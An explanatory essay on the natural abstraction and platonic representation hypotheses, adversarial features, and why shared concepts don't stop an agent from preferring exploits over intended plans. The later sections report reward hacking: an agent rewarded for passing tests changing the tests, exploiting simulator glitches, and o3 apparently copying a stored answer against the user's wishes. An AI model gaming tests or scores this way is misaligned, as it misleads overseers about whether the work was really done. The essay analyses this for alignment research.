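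John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that for most physical systems, a small summary holds all the information that matters far from the system, that many kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same summaries, and that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use.

Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* gives the example of a tree. The exact positions of its molecules don't help predict anything far away, because random disturbances drown out their effects. The concept "tree" summarizes the information that does. A system that could track every molecule wouldn't need the concept, but people and neural networks have limited capacity, so he expects both to use it.

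Two observers can still make identical predictions with different concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, one observer's concept must be translatable into the other's. Suppose Alice and Bob agree in all their predictions about two distant parts of a container of gas, and each uses some hidden variable to explain why the parts are related. Alice uses temperature. Once she knows the temperature, learning about one part gives her no further information about the other, and she could work out the temperature from either part alone. When both conditions hold, Bob's variable must contain enough information to determine the temperature, because it has to include all the information the two parts share.

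If Alice's variable fails the second condition, there is no such guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of one part as his variable. This would explain the relation between the parts just as well, but it might not determine Alice's variable.

The theorem doesn't limit how much work the translation takes. If Bob tracks individual molecules, he has to average over an enormous number of them to get the temperature. Until he learns to do that, he needs a very long plan to heat the gas, which Alice can represent as a single step.

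Commenters on Wentworth's post doubted that people share as many concepts as the hypothesis suggests. One argued that useful abstractions need not be unique, since several sets of concepts might each work well. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track an imagined reference island against the stars. Western anthropologists also had human brains and lived in the same world, but they had different tools. They struggled to understand the navigators' method, and the navigators were just as baffled by maps drawn from above.

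*Abstractions are not Natural* makes a similar objection about the senses, arguing that changing what a system can observe could probably prevent it from forming almost any given abstraction. Wentworth accepts that observers may use different concepts. For example, people on an island near the equator may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are distinct from one another, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow won't have slightly different versions of it. That would help a designer understand an agent's concepts, but it wouldn't tell her which concepts it has.

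### Measuring whether networks agree

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They measured this convergence using pictures and their captions. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that a vision network represented most similarly, then listed the captions that a language model represented as most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the average share of entries that match between the two lists.

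Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision networks more closely. Among 78 vision networks, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, that larger networks are more likely to find the best of these, and that networks favour simple solutions.

Still, the match between language and vision reached only 0.16 out of 1. With 1,024 pairs and lists of ten neighbours, unrelated networks would score about 0.01 for any one pair of layers. The networks agreed far more often than chance, but on fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement.

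They also limit their argument to systems that do many tasks well, since a specialised system may do better with shortcuts. A simulated creature trained only to move fast is specialised, so the hypothesis gives a designer more reason to expect shared concepts with a language model than with the creature.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger networks can look more similar than they are. Some measures give higher scores to wider networks even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deeper networks because more layers give more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions many times and counted only similarity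 above what the shuffled data produced.

For centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities between items at once, the correlation between a language model's ability and its match with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. Better networks seem to have more similar representations of which things are alike, but not of how alike they are.

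Later work suggests that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compared the shortest sets of links that join all the items in each network's representation. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), larger networks shared more of these links, but the trend was weaker when the links also had to be nearly the same length.

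None of these scores shows what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this the disjunction problem. For example, two networks may group photographs of boats together, one responding to the boats and the other to the water. Most of the evidence also concerns still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied convergence in models that predict the effects of actions, which are the models most relevant to finding strategies.

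### Patterns that networks use and people don't see

Networks can also converge on patterns that mean nothing to people. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such changes work because networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that do help predict the right label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse.

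In their main experiment, they took training pictures from ten categories, altered each one imperceptibly until a standard network put it in a different category, and labelled it with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary ones.

The new network classified 63.3 percent of the ordinary pictures correctly when the researchers chose the false categories at random. Guessing would give 10 percent, and normal training gave 95.3 percent. In a harder version, the researchers gave all the pictures in a category the same wrong label, with a different label for each category, so a network that learned from visible shapes would have called real dogs cats. The network trained this way still got 43.7 percent right, so it must have learned from the invisible changes.

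Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other network designs on the relabelled pictures from the harder version. The better a design learned from these pictures, the more often the original network's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of that design. Networks that learn from the same data can therefore converge on the same features, even if people don't use those features.

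Later papers disagree about how alien these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter test, arguing that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. As its title suggests, it doubts that they are as useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in a particular network instead of using such features.

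The relabelling experiment doesn't refute Wentworth's hypothesis. A faint pattern of pixels may predict a picture's label but carry no information about anything else, in which case it isn't a natural abstraction. But training only to predict labels doesn't discourage a network from using the pattern, just as training only on a score doesn't discourage an agent from exploiting a simulator bug.

### Shared concepts don't settle what to try

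Even observers with the same concepts can act differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where its internal state began to predict whether its answer would be correct. Similarity between the models' representations, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Models that gave different answers had slightly more similar representations than models that gave the same answer.

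The high figure is weak evidence of shared concepts, because Usama and Chang used CKA without Gröger and colleagues' correction. In another of their comparisons, untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864, higher than trained ones. The missing correction wouldn't easily explain the drop, since a model is usually as wide after the dividing point as before it. But the last layers prepare the model's output, and the models had different token vocabularies, so some of the drop may be unrelated to reasoning.

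Suppose a designer and an agent have the same 100 concepts for a programming task, and a plan combines three different concepts in order. Both can form the same 970,200 plans, but sharing the concepts doesn't determine which plan each considers first.

The order of search depends partly on which actions take little effort. An agent that can open every file in a folder almost instantly may look there first, while a person would start by reading the problem. The order also depends on what has worked before. A programmer whose colleagues review her code learns to fix the bug, but an agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to change the tests.

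### A larger search budget

More search can make up for some of these differences. An observer who makes N independent attempts will probably find most strategies whose chance of turning up on each attempt is well above 1/N, and miss most of those whose chance is well below it. If the chance is exactly 1/N, the observer has about a 63 percent chance of finding the strategy at least once in N attempts.

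Suppose three strategies earn full marks on a task and everything else fails. The table shows how likely each observer is to find each strategy at least once.

| Observer and strategy | Probability per attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer, intended plan | 0.6 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Designer, workaround | 0.01 | 9.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
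| Designer, exploit | 0.00002 | 0.02% | 2.0% | 86.5% |
| Agent, intended plan | 0.0002 | 0.2% | 18.1% | over 99.9% |
| Agent, workaround | 0.003 | 3.0% | 95.0% | over 99.9% |
| Agent, exploit | 0.2 | 89.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

After ten attempts, the designer has probably found only the intended plan and the agent only the exploit, but after 100,000 attempts each has probably found all three strategies.

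The agent's probability for the exploit is 10,000 times the designer's, so she needs 50,000 attempts on average, while the agent needs five. If she can think through 100 ideas a day, that takes 500 days. As with the invariance theorem, a limited gap between two observers can still take more search to close than either can carry out.

More search also doesn't help an agent find a strategy to which it assigns probability zero. For example, a designer who thinks only of ramps and walls won't find a glitch at the level of torques, however long they search.

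If there are infinitely many strategies, the two observers' lists may never match completely. Each increase in the search budget resolves some old disagreements, but it also lets one observer find new strategies that the other doesn't. However, any particular strategy that both consider possible will eventually appear on both lists.

Whether this agreement matters depends on when the search stops. If both observers stop at their first success, the designer ends up with the intended plan and the agent with the exploit, each about 98 percent of the time. A larger budget makes almost no difference, because they rarely use it. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, because it reinforces early successes.

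If both instead use the whole budget and keep the highest-scoring strategy, they will tend to agree once the budget is large enough. But if the exploit scores slightly higher than the intended plan, they will agree on the exploit.

### Finding an exploit and wanting it

The designer wouldn't use the exploit even if her own search found it, because she chose the score as a stand-in for what she wanted. She can learn more about the score by searching longer, and she can block the exploit once she finds it, but not wanting it doesn't change what the agent is rewarded for.

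In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth distinguishes learning a concept from aiming at it. A system that predicts people well must contain information about what they value, but someone still has to make those values the system's goal. Any data people collect about what they want is only a proxy, so a system that understands their wishes may still score better by modelling how they collected the data.

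He saw about a 70 percent chance that systems trained for prediction would come to represent human values in a simple form. If they did, he saw only a 10 to 20 percent chance that further training would produce a system that acted on those values. In a comment quoted in *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he later said the first estimate was really about the things people care about, such as trees or other people. He had raised that estimate to at least 85 percent, but was less certain that human values themselves are a natural abstraction.

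OpenAI's o3 shows the same gap on a small scale. It could tell that the user didn't want it to copy a stored answer, but its training may have rewarded looking for one.
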